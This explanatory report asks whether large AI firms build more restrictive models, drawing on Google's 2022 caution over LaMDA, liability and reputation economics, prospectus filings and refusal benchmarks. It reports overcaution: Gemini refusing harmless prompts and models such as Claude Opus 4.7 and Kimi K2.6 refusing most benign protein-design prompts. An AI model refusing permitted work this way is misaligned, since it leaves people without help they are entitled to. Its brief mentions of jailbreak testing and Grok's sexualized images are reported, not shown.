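# Firm Size, Reputational Risk and How Restrictive AI Models Are

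## The claim, and what it means for an AI model to be restrictive

AI models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude do most of what people ask and decline the rest. Companies differ in what their models decline, and a common explanation is company size. Large, established firms have more reputation to lose from an embarrassing or harmful answer, so they are said to make more cautious models than startups or developers who publish their models for anyone to run. Google executives gave their staff a version of this explanation in December 2022.

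### Google holds back LaMDA

OpenAI, then a startup backed by Microsoft, released ChatGPT in late November 2022. Google already had a comparable system, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), but had not released it as a product. At an all-staff meeting the next month, employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, and Jeff Dean, the head of its AI division, answered that a mistake would hurt Google more than it would hurt OpenAI, because people have to trust the answers they get from Google. Dean spoke of "reputational risk" and said the company was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to a CNBC report that Newsio (2022) republished. At the time, ChatGPT had just passed 1 million users, while Google's search engine had billions and the company's market value was more than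 $1.2 trillion.

The fear was that one product could damage trust in another. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* questioned whether users would still trust Google's search results as much if LaMDA began to produce hateful misinformation. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* also gave Google's size and reputation as the reasons for holding back. But both articles drew on the same CNBC report of a single meeting, at which executives were explaining to worried staff why a rival had got ahead of them.

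Dean's remarks were also mainly about accuracy, not refusal. He complained that chatbots "make stuff up", and his example was a model's claim that elephants lay the largest eggs. He named bias, toxicity and safety as concerns too, but put factual accuracy first for anything resembling search. Having a model decline more requests does little to prevent confident errors. The episode shows a large firm delaying a release, which is related to making a model refuse more but is a different kind of caution. Not every large firm was this cautious. Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, and Gizmodo recalled that Tay was expressing sympathy for Hitler within 24 hours.

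Google's caution gave way quickly. Pichai declared a "code red", and the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, came back to review the company's AI strategy. By January 2023 Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year, according to a New York Times report that the Deccan Herald carried. In an internal slide presentation that the Times had seen, Google made accuracy, safety and the removal of misinformation priorities for the planned demonstration of a search engine with chatbot features. For other products it set a lower bar and aimed to curb such problems, without promising to prevent them. That fits the reputational account well, since the strictest standard went to the product on which Google had the most to lose. But the primary risks that Google listed in the slides were copyright, privacy and antitrust, which are legal matters.

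On 6 February 2023, Pichai (2023) announced Bard, a chatbot running on a lightweight version of LaMDA, in *An important next step on our AI journey*. It went to "trusted testers" first, and a public release was due "in the coming weeks". Elias (2023) reported for CNBC, in *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting*, that employees called the presentation "rushed" and "botched" and that Alphabet's shares fell by almost 9%. In March, Bard's product lead told staff that it had still not launched.

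Waiting was riskier for Google in February than in December because a rival's chatbot now threatened the search business that the company's caution was meant to protect. Google's reputation was no less valuable than before.

### The claim as a chain

Stated in full, the claim has four links.

1. A large company has more to lose from a bad output. The relevant quantity is its exposed value, the part of the company's worth that a scandal over its AI could reduce, including its other products.
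2. Because it has more to lose, it sets stricter rules, and its models refuse more.
3. Some of the users it refuses or bans leave for a service with weaker safeguards. This movement is displacement.
4. The harm moves with them, so the large company's caution protects its brand without making the public much safer.

Any of these links can fail while the others hold. A scandal may hurt a large company less than its executives fear. A company with a great deal to lose may invest in more precise filters and refuse less. Refused users may rephrase the request or give up. Those who leave may have harmless requests, in which case the cautious company loses customers but no harm moves elsewhere. Evidence for one link is therefore not evidence for the next, and Google's conduct in 2022 bears only on the first link and part of the second.

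### Where a request can be declined

A developer's behavior policy is the set of rules for what its model will and will not do. Its safeguards are the layers of measures that enforce those rules.

The deepest layer of restriction is training. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, and this behavior stays with the model wherever it is used. Training can change how often a model refuses by a large amount from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in a test with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

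System instructions are text that whoever runs the service places before the user's first message. They can tell the model to avoid a subject or to treat it in a certain way.

Filters are programs separate from the model, often AI classifiers, that read the request or the answer and block it. They can be crude. Google's adjustable filters score how likely a text is to be unsafe, not how bad the harm would be, so "The robot punched me" may score higher than "The robot slashed me up", an example from Google's developer guide, *Safety settings*.

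Account rules depend on who is asking. OpenAI refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that it judges to be higher risk, and its *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra keeps to age-appropriate limits for users under 18. Account rules also include bans, age checks, and programs that give vetted professionals more access than the public.

In June 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, showed how much the outer layers matter when it launched one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers with the cyber safeguards lifted. The company's size, its reputation and the model's training were the same in both cases, so firm size can't explain the difference in what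 the two products will do.

Fable 5 also shows that "refusal" can be hard to define. When a classifier fires, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified of the switch. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions. A tester who counts only outright refusals would miss many of these cases, even though the model the user chose did not provide what they asked for.

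How restrictive a model is also depends on the access path, meaning the way someone reaches it. The main paths are the consumer app, the developer interface (API), which lets programmers send requests from their own software, and third-party hosts. Anthropic's apps begin every conversation with a system prompt that the company sometimes revises, and according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, those revisions do not apply to the API. For developers who use recent Gemini models, Google leaves its adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content off by default, but developers can switch them on.

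The API is sometimes more restrictive than ChatGPT. If OpenAI's monitor for unauthorized actions pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but on the API the task stops.

Restrictiveness is how much a deployed product declines, measured by its refusal rate on a stated set of prompts. A high refusal rate is not a defect if the prompts ask for nerve-agent recipes. Over-refusal is the narrower fault of declining requests that are legitimate by the tester's standard, and testers' standards differ.

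### Open weights

An open-weight model is one that lets anyone download, run and alter its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2024) uses a spectrum of openness from researchers at Stanford. At one end are models like Google DeepMind's Flamingo, which only its developer could use. Further along are OpenAI's GPT-4, which the public could use but not look inside, and Meta's Llama 2, whose weights outsiders could inspect and modify.

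Of the layers above, only the training comes with a downloaded open-weight model, and further training can weaken it. Whoever runs the copy chooses any system instructions, filters and account rules. How restrictive the model is therefore depends on who runs it and whether they have altered it. The developer's own chatbot may decline a request that someone else's altered copy fulfils.

"Open-weight" is also no synonym for "small". Meta was one of the largest companies in the world when it released Llama 2.

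### What "size" means

People who say big companies are more cautious may mean any of four quantities, and how companies rank depends on which one is used.

Revenue is the simplest measure of a firm's size. Alphabet's was $127.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The number of users is another measure, and the Gemini app had reached 1 billion by then. Market value is what investors think a company's future profits are worth, so it can be far higher than revenue.

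The argument depends on exposed value, which no company publishes. Alphabet's accounts do show that search and related services brought in $63.35 billion, about half of that quarter's revenue. Pichai and Dean were worried about this business in 2022, and a scandal over Gemini could hurt it even if Gemini itself earned little. However, such a scandal might put very little of that revenue at risk.

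| Company | Main business | What a scandal over its AI could reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Search advertising, cloud computing | Trust in Search, and business customers of its cloud |
| Amazon | Retail, cloud computing | The shop and the cloud business |
| Meta | Advertising on Facebook and Instagram | Advertisers and users of its social networks |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and access to its models | Nearly the whole company, but little outside AI |
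| Anthropic | Access to Claude, largely for businesses | Nearly the whole company, but little outside AI |
| xAI | The Grok chatbot | The social network X and Elon Musk's other ventures |
| Mistral | Models and services for businesses, from France | Its business customers |
| DeepSeek | Open-weight models, from China | Little beyond its own name |
| Moonshot | The Kimi models, from China | Little beyond its own name |

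Google, Amazon and Meta have much more revenue than the other six. Ranking by chatbot users instead would put OpenAI near the top, but not Amazon. User counts are less informative for DeepSeek and other open-weight developers, because nobody can count the people who run a downloaded copy.

The table also shows that "more to lose" is ambiguous. Google has more dollars at stake than Anthropic, but a scandal that ruined trust in Claude could put Anthropic out of business, while Google would still have its search engine. Google should be stricter if caution depends on the dollars at risk, and Anthropic should be stricter if it depends on the share of the company at risk.

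OpenAI and Anthropic were startups when the claim took shape, but both are now incumbents in the sense that each has an established business and a brand that an AI scandal could damage. A comparison that still classes them as startups is out of date. In January 2023 the Times described OpenAI as a small company, and Bove (2023), in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*, called it a startup that had just received $10 billion from Microsoft. In the Bard announcement, Pichai named Anthropic among the startups that Google was helping with computing power. ChatGPT grew from 1 million users in December 2022 to 100 million weekly users by November 2023. By 2026 Anthropic was consulting the US government about who should have its strongest model, and the payments company Stripe was using Fable 5 to rewrite a codebase of 50 million lines.

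### Three kinds of restricted content

Much of the disagreement about restrictive models comes from people who are thinking of different requests.

The reputational argument fits offensive and political speech best, because most of it is lawful, the direct harm is usually small, and a screenshot can embarrass a company within hours. Even here, companies' restrictiveness did not line up neatly with their size in early 2024. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama examined six chatbots, from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the much smaller AI21 Labs, Cohere and Inflection, and found that all six companies had broad rules against hate speech. They then gave each chatbot 28 prompts on subjects such as abortion, colonialism and transgender athletes, and most of the chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama call these results anecdotal because they submitted each prompt only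 once.

Adults may lawfully seek sexual content and companionship, meaning chatbots that act as a friend or partner. The hard cases concern minors and people who come to depend on the chatbot, so age checks and account rules are often more important safeguards than word filters.

Help with biological weapons or cyberattacks differs from both because the harm can be severe and falls on people who never used the product. Google lets developers adjust its filters for hate speech or sexual content, but its *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as harms against which the protections always stay on. A company worried only about casualties might draw the line there, but so might one worried only about its reputation, since an app that swears carries the app developer's brand and not Google's. The settings alone therefore don't show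 which concern motivated them.

Requests of this third kind are also hard to sort, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker can ask the same question. For now, Anthropic routes most of Fable 5's biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. The company acknowledges that these safeguards are too broad, and says it accepted this to release the model sooner.

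## How a bad output becomes a cost to the company

A bad answer from a chatbot usually costs the developer nothing, because only the user sees it. It becomes expensive when other people notice it, blame the company and can make the company pay. The first part of the claim is that this threat is greater for a large company. The economic reasoning behind it dates from the 1980s and was originally about products whose quality buyers can't check in advance.

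### Reputation as a bond

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked why a firm would deliver good quality if customers can't judge it before they buy and no court will enforce the firm's promises. In their model, customers pay a trusted firm a premium over its costs, and they leave for good if it cheats them. The firm stays honest as long as the future premiums are worth more than the one-off gain from cheating. Suppose a good name brings in an extra $2 million a year. At an interest rate of 10%, that income is worth $20 million today, so the firm would cheat for a one-off gain of $30 million but not for $10 million. The good name works like a bond, a deposit that the firm forfeits if it cheats. Spending on a logo or advertising adds to the deposit, because the firm can't recover that money once its customers have gone.

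Carl Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) explains how firms build a reputation. A new firm has to sell good products cheaply until buyers learn to trust it, and the higher prices it charges later are the return on that investment. A newcomer therefore has little reputation to lose.

This theory only partly fits AI models. In both theoretical models, the customer who received the bad product punishes the seller. But a user who talks a chatbot into an obscene joke got what they asked for and has no complaint. The punishment comes mostly from onlookers, such as journalists, regulators, advertisers and customers who saw a screenshot. The theory fits better when the chatbot confidently gives a wrong answer and the user later finds out.

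### A rule for when to loosen

Consider a company deciding whether to relax its behavior policy, for instance by letting its image generator depict real politicians. If it cares only about its own value, it should do so when

extra profit > Δq × λ × V

Here Δq is the added chance of a scandal, λ (lambda) is the share of value that a scandal would destroy, and V is the exposed value. The right-hand side is the expected loss. The table applies the rule to two companies, and all its numbers are invented.

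| | Incumbent | Startup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra profit from loosening | $10 million | $10 million |
| Added chance of a scandal (Δq) | 2% | 2% |
| Share of value lost in a scandal (λ) | 1% | 30% |
| Exposed value (V) | $500 billion | $300 million |
| Expected loss | $100 million | $1.8 million |
| Better choice | Stay strict | Loosen |

A scandal would take only 1% of the incumbent's value, but that is $5 billion, while the startup would lose $90 million. The incumbent should loosen only if doing so adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a scandal. The startup should loosen even if a scandal would destroy it, because a 2% chance of losing $300 million is an expected loss of only $6 million.

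This result depends heavily on the assumption that both companies gain the same $10 million. An incumbent with a billion users would normally gain more from a popular feature than a startup would. For the startup, $10 million is 3.3% of its exposed value. If the incumbent also gained 3.3%, it would make almost $17 billion and should clearly loosen its model's restrictions. If the extra profit grows in proportion to V, then V cancels out of both sides and size has no effect.

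The argument therefore works best for a company whose AI product earns little but shares a name with a business that earns a lot. Google was in that position in 2022, when LaMDA earned nothing and Search earned most of the company's money. OpenAI and Anthropic are not, because nearly all their value comes from AI, so their potential gains from a looser model have grown along with their potential losses. The argument gives a reason to expect caution from companies with a large business outside AI, but not from large companies in general.

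The added chance of a scandal may also depend on firm size. A model with more users has more opportunities to produce something awful, and reporters test Gemini harder than they test an unknown app. But a rich company can pay for filters that catch more bad outputs without refusing more good requests.

The rule also leaves out harm to anyone outside the company, unless that harm becomes a cost to the company. A tasteless joke that spreads online can therefore count for more than dangerous advice that nobody traces to the model.

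### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Courts are supposed to close that gap by making companies pay for the harm they do. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Steven Shavell, 1986) studies people and firms that can't pay for all the harm they cause. A court can order a company worth $300 million to pay $5 billion, but the victims will get $300 million at most. Such a company has too little reason to be careful. It also has less reason to buy insurance, since part of the premium would pay for losses it wouldn't otherwise have to cover.

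A safeguard that costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $5 billion disaster from 3% to 1% (these numbers are also invented) prevents $100 million of expected harm, so it is well worth having. A company that would have to pay the full $5 billion would save that $100 million in expected losses, so it buys the safeguard. The company with $300 million would save only 2% of that, or $6 million, so it doesn't buy the safeguard.

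The cutoff depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm however careful it was, and it would need more than $1 billion in assets for this safeguard to pay for itself. Under a negligence rule, a careful company owes nothing, so buying the safeguard removes the whole 3% chance of having to pay, and about $670 million in assets would be enough.

Once a company can cover the damage, more wealth doesn't increase what it stands to lose. If the damage is $5 billion, a company with $10 billion and one with $1 trillion both stand to lose the full amount. The judgment-proof problem is therefore a reason to expect less care from very small developers, but not to expect more from Alphabet than from Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus for Anthropic's public share sale, put the company's funds on hand at $131 billion.

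A big enough disaster would make any company judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owed. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and perhaps of the whole insurance industry. The difference between large and small companies shrinks for the most severe harms, such as a biological attack, because none of them would pay in full.

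### Two tests from other industries

In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins looked for evidence of the judgment-proof problem in American industry. Some jobs expose workers to substances that cause cancer decades later. By then, a small firm may have closed or be unable to pay damages, so companies have an incentive to leave dangerous work to small firms. Ringleb and Wiggins compared how hazardous each industry's work was with how its number of small firms changed between 1967 and 1980. They estimated that the wish to escape liability had raised the number of small US corporations by about 20%.

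The effect is large, but it comes from a comparison across industries over 13 years in which much else changed. The comparison counts firms rather than injuries, so it can't show that the small firms were less careful. The hazards were also slow to emerge, and lawsuits came long after the profits, whereas a chatbot scandal can break within a day, while the developer is still in business.

Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2009) tested the reputational half of the argument in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, using records from Los Angeles County, where health inspectors score restaurant kitchens out of 100. Until January 1998, diners could not see the result at the door. A dirty kitchen in one branch of a chain can put diners off the others, whereas an independent restaurant risks only its own reputation. Jin and Leslie found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason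 to stay clean. Franchised branches, whose owners keep the profits of one restaurant but share the chain's name, tended to free-ride on the chain's reputation. Reputation was also a stronger incentive in areas with more repeat customers, for chains and independents alike.

The restaurant study is the closer match to the claim about AI, because the chain's other branches correspond to Google's other products. But hygiene improved significantly after the county began requiring restaurants to post a hygiene grade in January 1998. Even restaurants with a reputation to protect had been less clean than they could have been, because diners couldn't see into the kitchen. Users of AI models similarly can't see most of what a model does.

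### Alphabet's share price after Bard and Gemini

Investors can punish a company faster than anyone else. The first of two well-known cases at Alphabet came in February 2023, when an advertisement for Bard included the chatbot's false claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. A European telescope had taken that picture in 2004. Alphabet's shares closed nearly 8% down on 8 February, which reduced the company's market value by about $100 billion.

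A loss of 8% would be a very high λ for one mistake about astronomy. The wider market fell by only about 1% that day, so Alphabet's fall was mostly specific to the company, but the mistake was not the only possible cause. Microsoft had presented a new version of its Bing search engine, built on OpenAI's technology, the day before, and Google's event on 8 February disappointed viewers. Investors may well have become less confident that Google could defend Search, taking the error as a sign that it was behind. If so, the lesson for Google was to improve its chatbot quickly, which is nearly the opposite of what the reputational account implies.

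In February 2024, Google got into trouble by being too careful. Users found that Gemini would draw Black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Second World War, and that it declined some requests for pictures of white people. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. On 26 February, Alphabet's shares closed about 4.4% lower, a loss of roughly $80 billion in market value.

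Prabhakar Raghavan, who then ran Google's search business, said Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense. He said the model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and had refused harmless prompts. Google had been trying to avoid the familiar scandal of an image generator that draws only white people as doctors or executives, but it caused a different scandal. When strictness itself embarrasses the company, loosening the model makes a scandal less likely, so Δq in the rule above is negative. A company with a large exposed value then has more reason to loosen its model than a startup does.

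Alphabet's shares were back above their earlier level within about two months of the Bard error and about one month of the Gemini one. Other news moved the price in the meantime, so the recovery doesn't prove that the damage was temporary. But one-day falls are a poor guide to λ, and the true figure for both episodes could be close to zero.

### Customers, courts, app stores and payment companies

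Business customers matter most to a company like Anthropic, which sells largely to them. A bank that builds its software on Claude has to answer for what Claude does. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* lists damaged trust among businesses as one way a safety failure could hurt investors, along with legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs and slower releases. Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, that Anthropic gets a large part of its revenue from a few customers, including Microsoft and SpaceX. Losing a few such customers could hurt Anthropic badly, whereas a consumer app with millions of subscribers doesn't depend that heavily on any one of them.

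Advertisers can withdraw their money overnight, but this threatens only companies that sell advertising, such as Google, Meta and xAI's sister company X.

Courts and regulators work more slowly. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought Grok's developer, xAI, in February 2026. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX told investors about investigations in several countries and proposed class actions over sexualized images made with Grok. It had already lost access to certain markets because of such inquiries. Ireland's privacy regulator opened a large inquiry into Grok in February 2026 under the EU's data protection law.

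SpaceX also noted that regulators increasingly base fines on a company's global revenue. Under the EU's data protection law, the maximum is 4% of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. The same violation can therefore cost a larger company more, which is the closest the claim about size comes to being written into law. But the €20 million alternative can make the maximum fine larger relative to revenue for a small company. For a startup with €5 million in annual revenue, it is four times that revenue.

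App stores and payment companies put even small firms at risk. They set rules for what an app may do, and a developer that breaks those rules can lose its customers or its income within days. SpaceX listed removal from Apple's and Google's app stores among its risks and said it must meet payment processors' terms. The Jerusalem Post reported that in early 2026, US lawmakers demanded that both stores drop Grok and X over the images. When SpaceX filed in June, it still described removal as a possibility.

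In April 2025, Civitai, a small company that runs a website for sharing image-generation models, banned several kinds of extreme sexual content to satisfy the companies that handle its card payments. In May it also banned models that imitate real people. Its payment processor stopped serving it that month anyway, because Civitai still allowed AI-generated explicit images, and customers could no longer pay by card.

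Civitai tightened its rules twice within two months, although it had almost no value at risk outside its own site and, if reputation were the only pressure, should have been free to do as it liked. The large companies it dealt with were cautious because of their own reputations and legal risks, and they made some of that caution a condition of doing business with Civitai. Comparing Civitai with Grok suggests that small firms may be treated more harshly, though two cases can't establish this. One possible reason is that an app store loses much less by dropping a small developer than by dropping one of the world's best-known apps.

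This pressure reaches only developers who need a store or a card payment. Someone who publishes a model's weights for free needs neither.

### What SpaceX and Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus, called an S-1, that lists what could go wrong. SpaceX and Anthropic both filed one in 2026. Companies also list risks to protect themselves from later lawsuits, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access* points out that a listed risk is not a forecast. Still, the two filings show which outputs and policies each company thought could cost it money.

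SpaceX deliberately offers a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice in Grok, even though it told investors that these carry "heightened risks, including reputational harm". The risks it named cover most of the ways a bad output can cost a company money: explicit content, misinformation, imagery made without the subject's consent, a backlash from users or advertisers, and limits on where and through whom SpaceX can sell.

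As of December 2025, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible losses in court, according to Wired's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. Only part of that was for complaints about Grok's images. By August 2026 the reserve had fallen to $354 million (MLex, *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*, 2026). The disputes SpaceX described then also covered privacy, patents and content moderation (Swift, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, 2026). The reserve may have shrunk because SpaceX paid settlements or because it now expects to pay less. Losses could still exceed the reserve, because it covers only those that are probable and that the company can reasonably estimate, which leaves out lawsuits whose outcome is still open.

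Even the whole $530 million is small for SpaceX, at about 2% of the company's cash at the end of 2025 and about 0.03% of the $1.75 trillion valuation it hoped for when listing. Investors still put in $75 billion when SpaceX listed on 12 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). They might have paid more for a company without Grok's lawsuits, but nobody can observe that price.

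SpaceX's purchase of xAI does not fit easily with the claim about size. Grok's new owner also had a rocket business and the Starlink satellite network to lose, so if exposed value simply meant company size, Grok should have become much stricter. In March 2026, a month after the deal, Musk said that anything allowed in an R-rated movie is allowed in Grok's image generator, as quoted in PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. Grok's permissive modes had gained extra safeguards and paywall restrictions since their release, but they were still available when SpaceX filed. One explanation is that a scandal over Grok would do little harm to the rest of SpaceX, because people who need a satellite launched have few alternatives and little reason to care about a chatbot. Google's position differs because Search and Gemini do much the same job for the same people under the same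 name.

Another explanation is that shareholders have little power over the decision. Musk's shares give him enough votes to control any matter that shareholders decide. Outside investors will not control Anthropic either. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board. Investors in both companies can sell their shares, but they can't vote for a stricter or looser model.

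Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, by Ortutay's count. It also emphasized different risks, warning that its models might advance faster than its safety measures, that criminals might use them for cyberattacks or weapons, and that the models might cause harm on their own. It linked these dangers to its reputation and business. Page counts are a poor measure of how worried a company is, though, and Mowshowitz read the same document as playing the danger down. In his view, Anthropic mostly treated misbehaving models as an ordinary business problem and tried to sound like a normal company.

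Anthropic's filing also described a cost of being strict. The company had refused to let the US military use Claude for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, which lost Anthropic the federal government as a customer, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end, and that customers might delay purchases or go elsewhere, Nolan reported. SpaceX's filing describes the opposite risk, that Grok's looser modes could cost the company money by driving away advertisers or leading regulators to restrict those modes.

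### Collective reputation

Some of the cost of a bad output falls on companies that had nothing to do with it. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI "could trigger broad reputational damage to the AI industry", along with a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models did no harm.

Jean Tirole explained in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) that when outsiders can't see much of an individual's record, they judge the individual partly by the group. A group's good name gives each member a reason to behave well, because a member caught misbehaving loses the benefit of belonging. If the group has a bad name, newcomers meet suspicion whatever they do, so they gain little from behaving well, and when they behave badly they confirm the suspicion. The bad reputation and the bad behavior can therefore persist long after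 the members who ruined the group's name have left.

People who are hostile to AI in general judge AI companies as a group. In August 2026, Gizmodo cited a CNBC report that Anthropic would list public dislike of AI and its data centers as a key risk. The prospectus did name opposition to data centers. Anthropic can't do much about this hostility by making Claude refuse more requests.

The rule above doesn't account for how a shared reputation affects the decision to loosen restrictions. Anthropic's behavior policy has little influence on whether another developer causes a disaster, so that risk is no reason for Anthropic to be stricter or looser. And when a startup works out its own expected loss, it leaves out what its scandal would cost Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. If a scandal at the startup in the table reduced the rest of the industry's combined value of $2 trillion (another invented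 figure) by just 0.1%, the damage would be $2 billion, more than 20 times the startup's own loss of $90 million. Small developers are therefore likely to take more risk than the industry as a whole would want, and the incumbents bear most of the resulting losses.

A rival's scandal can also help a careful company. Anthropic courts business customers by stressing safety, and some of them might switch to it after a disaster elsewhere. Whether Anthropic gains or loses depends on who is reacting. A bank choosing between Claude and Grok can distinguish Anthropic from xAI and has good reason to. If legislators respond to the same disaster with a law on frontier AI, it will probably apply to both companies.

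## Do larger companies' models refuse more? The measurements

If larger companies set stricter rules, their models should refuse more of the same prompts. Researchers and journalists have compared developers' models on this measure since 2024. None set out to test the effect of company size, but their results allow a rough check. In biology, the largest companies' models are among the least restrictive. For political speech the results are mixed, and the clearest support for the claim comes from a small test of consumer chatbots in 2024.

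### Biology

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 with 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts form 47 sets of three, and within each set the task stays the same while the target protein changes. One set asks for a protein that binds tightly to a target. In the benign version, the target is EGFR, a human protein. In the borderline version, it is a protein from the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. In the dual-use version, where the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons, it is a bacterial toxin on the US government's list of dangerous agents. Since the three versions are otherwise nearly alike, a model that refuses only some of them is probably reacting to the target.

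Each model received each prompt five times through a developer interface, with the same short system instruction. AI judges labeled every answer as full help, partial help, a deflection, an outright refusal or no usable answer. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 control prompts that any model should refuse, because each is a request for practical steps toward a harmful goal with no stated medical or defensive purpose.

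The table shows eight of the 19 models. For the main prompts, it counts both outright refusals and deflections.

| Model | Developer | Type of company | Benign | Dual-use | All 141 prompts | Should-refuse control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | Startup | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Large, nearly all AI | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 100% |
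| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Large, nearly all AI | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | Part of SpaceX | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Technology giant | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 96.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | Amazon | Technology giant | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 9.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | Startup | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | Technology giant | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1.3% |

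Google, Amazon and Meta, the largest companies in the table by revenue, had three of the four lowest overall rates. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from a startup, had the highest. Two other very large companies in the test, Nvidia and Alibaba, also had low rates, at 2.7% and 4.7%.

Small companies' models don't consistently refuse more either. Mistral's model refused almost nothing, and both of DeepSeek's models had refusal rates below 1%. The four models with high rates come from Moonshot, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which differ widely in size.

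Two of the low refusal rates need qualifying. Llama 3.3 is an older open-weight model that Weidener and colleagues reached through a third-party host, so its rate is weak evidence of what Meta allows in its own apps. Gemini often gave partial help where other models refused. On the dual-use prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 each gave full help 16.2% of the time. Grok refused nearly all the rest, while Gemini mostly gave incomplete answers with caveats. Counting only refusals therefore makes Grok look almost five times as strict. Nobody has yet checked whether Gemini's partial answers would help an attacker.

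### Refusing the right things

A high refusal rate can simply mean that a model refuses everything. Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3% of the dual-use prompts, but also 91.5% of the benign ones. To measure how well a model tells the two apart, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

J = share of dangerous prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

A perfect model scores 1. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and so does a model that refuses nothing. With the dual-use prompts as the dangerous ones and the benign prompts as the harmless ones, two of the scores are:

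- Grok 4.20: 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787
- Claude Opus 4.7: 1.000 − 0.766 = 0.234

Opus 4.7 refused every dual-use prompt, but also more than three quarters of the benign ones. Grok had the best score of the 19 models, although six others refused more often. Kimi scored 0.038.

The score depends on which prompts count as dangerous. The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, so a developer might reasonably want its model to answer them. If the control prompts replace them, Gemini 3.1 Pro's J rises from 0.132 to 0.922, because it refused 96% of the control prompts and only 3.8% of the benign ones. On this version of the score, Google's and Nvidia's models (0.922 and 0.889) rank near the top, and Amazon's and Meta's (0.093 and 0.013) rank near the bottom. Company size therefore predicts good judgment no better than it predicts strictness.

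Refusal rates also vary widely between models from the same company. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each refused about a third of the benign prompts, but Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. That increase of 43 percentage points is larger than the gap between Opus 4.6 and Amazon's Nova Pro, which refused none. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused all of the control prompts, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini refused 10.7%. Company size can't explain these differences, just as it can't explain the one between Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

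After adjusting for the task and the level of risk, Weidener and colleagues found that the odds of a refusal (refusals divided by other answers) were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for other developers' models. They attribute this to the access path, not to the trained model alone. In the control set, every Claude refusal was returned as a filter block. In the main set, the judges attributed 99.8% of Claude's refusals to a safety policy, which suggests a few stock messages rather than case-by-case reasoning. The test may therefore have measured a filter that Anthropic could loosen without retraining Claude.

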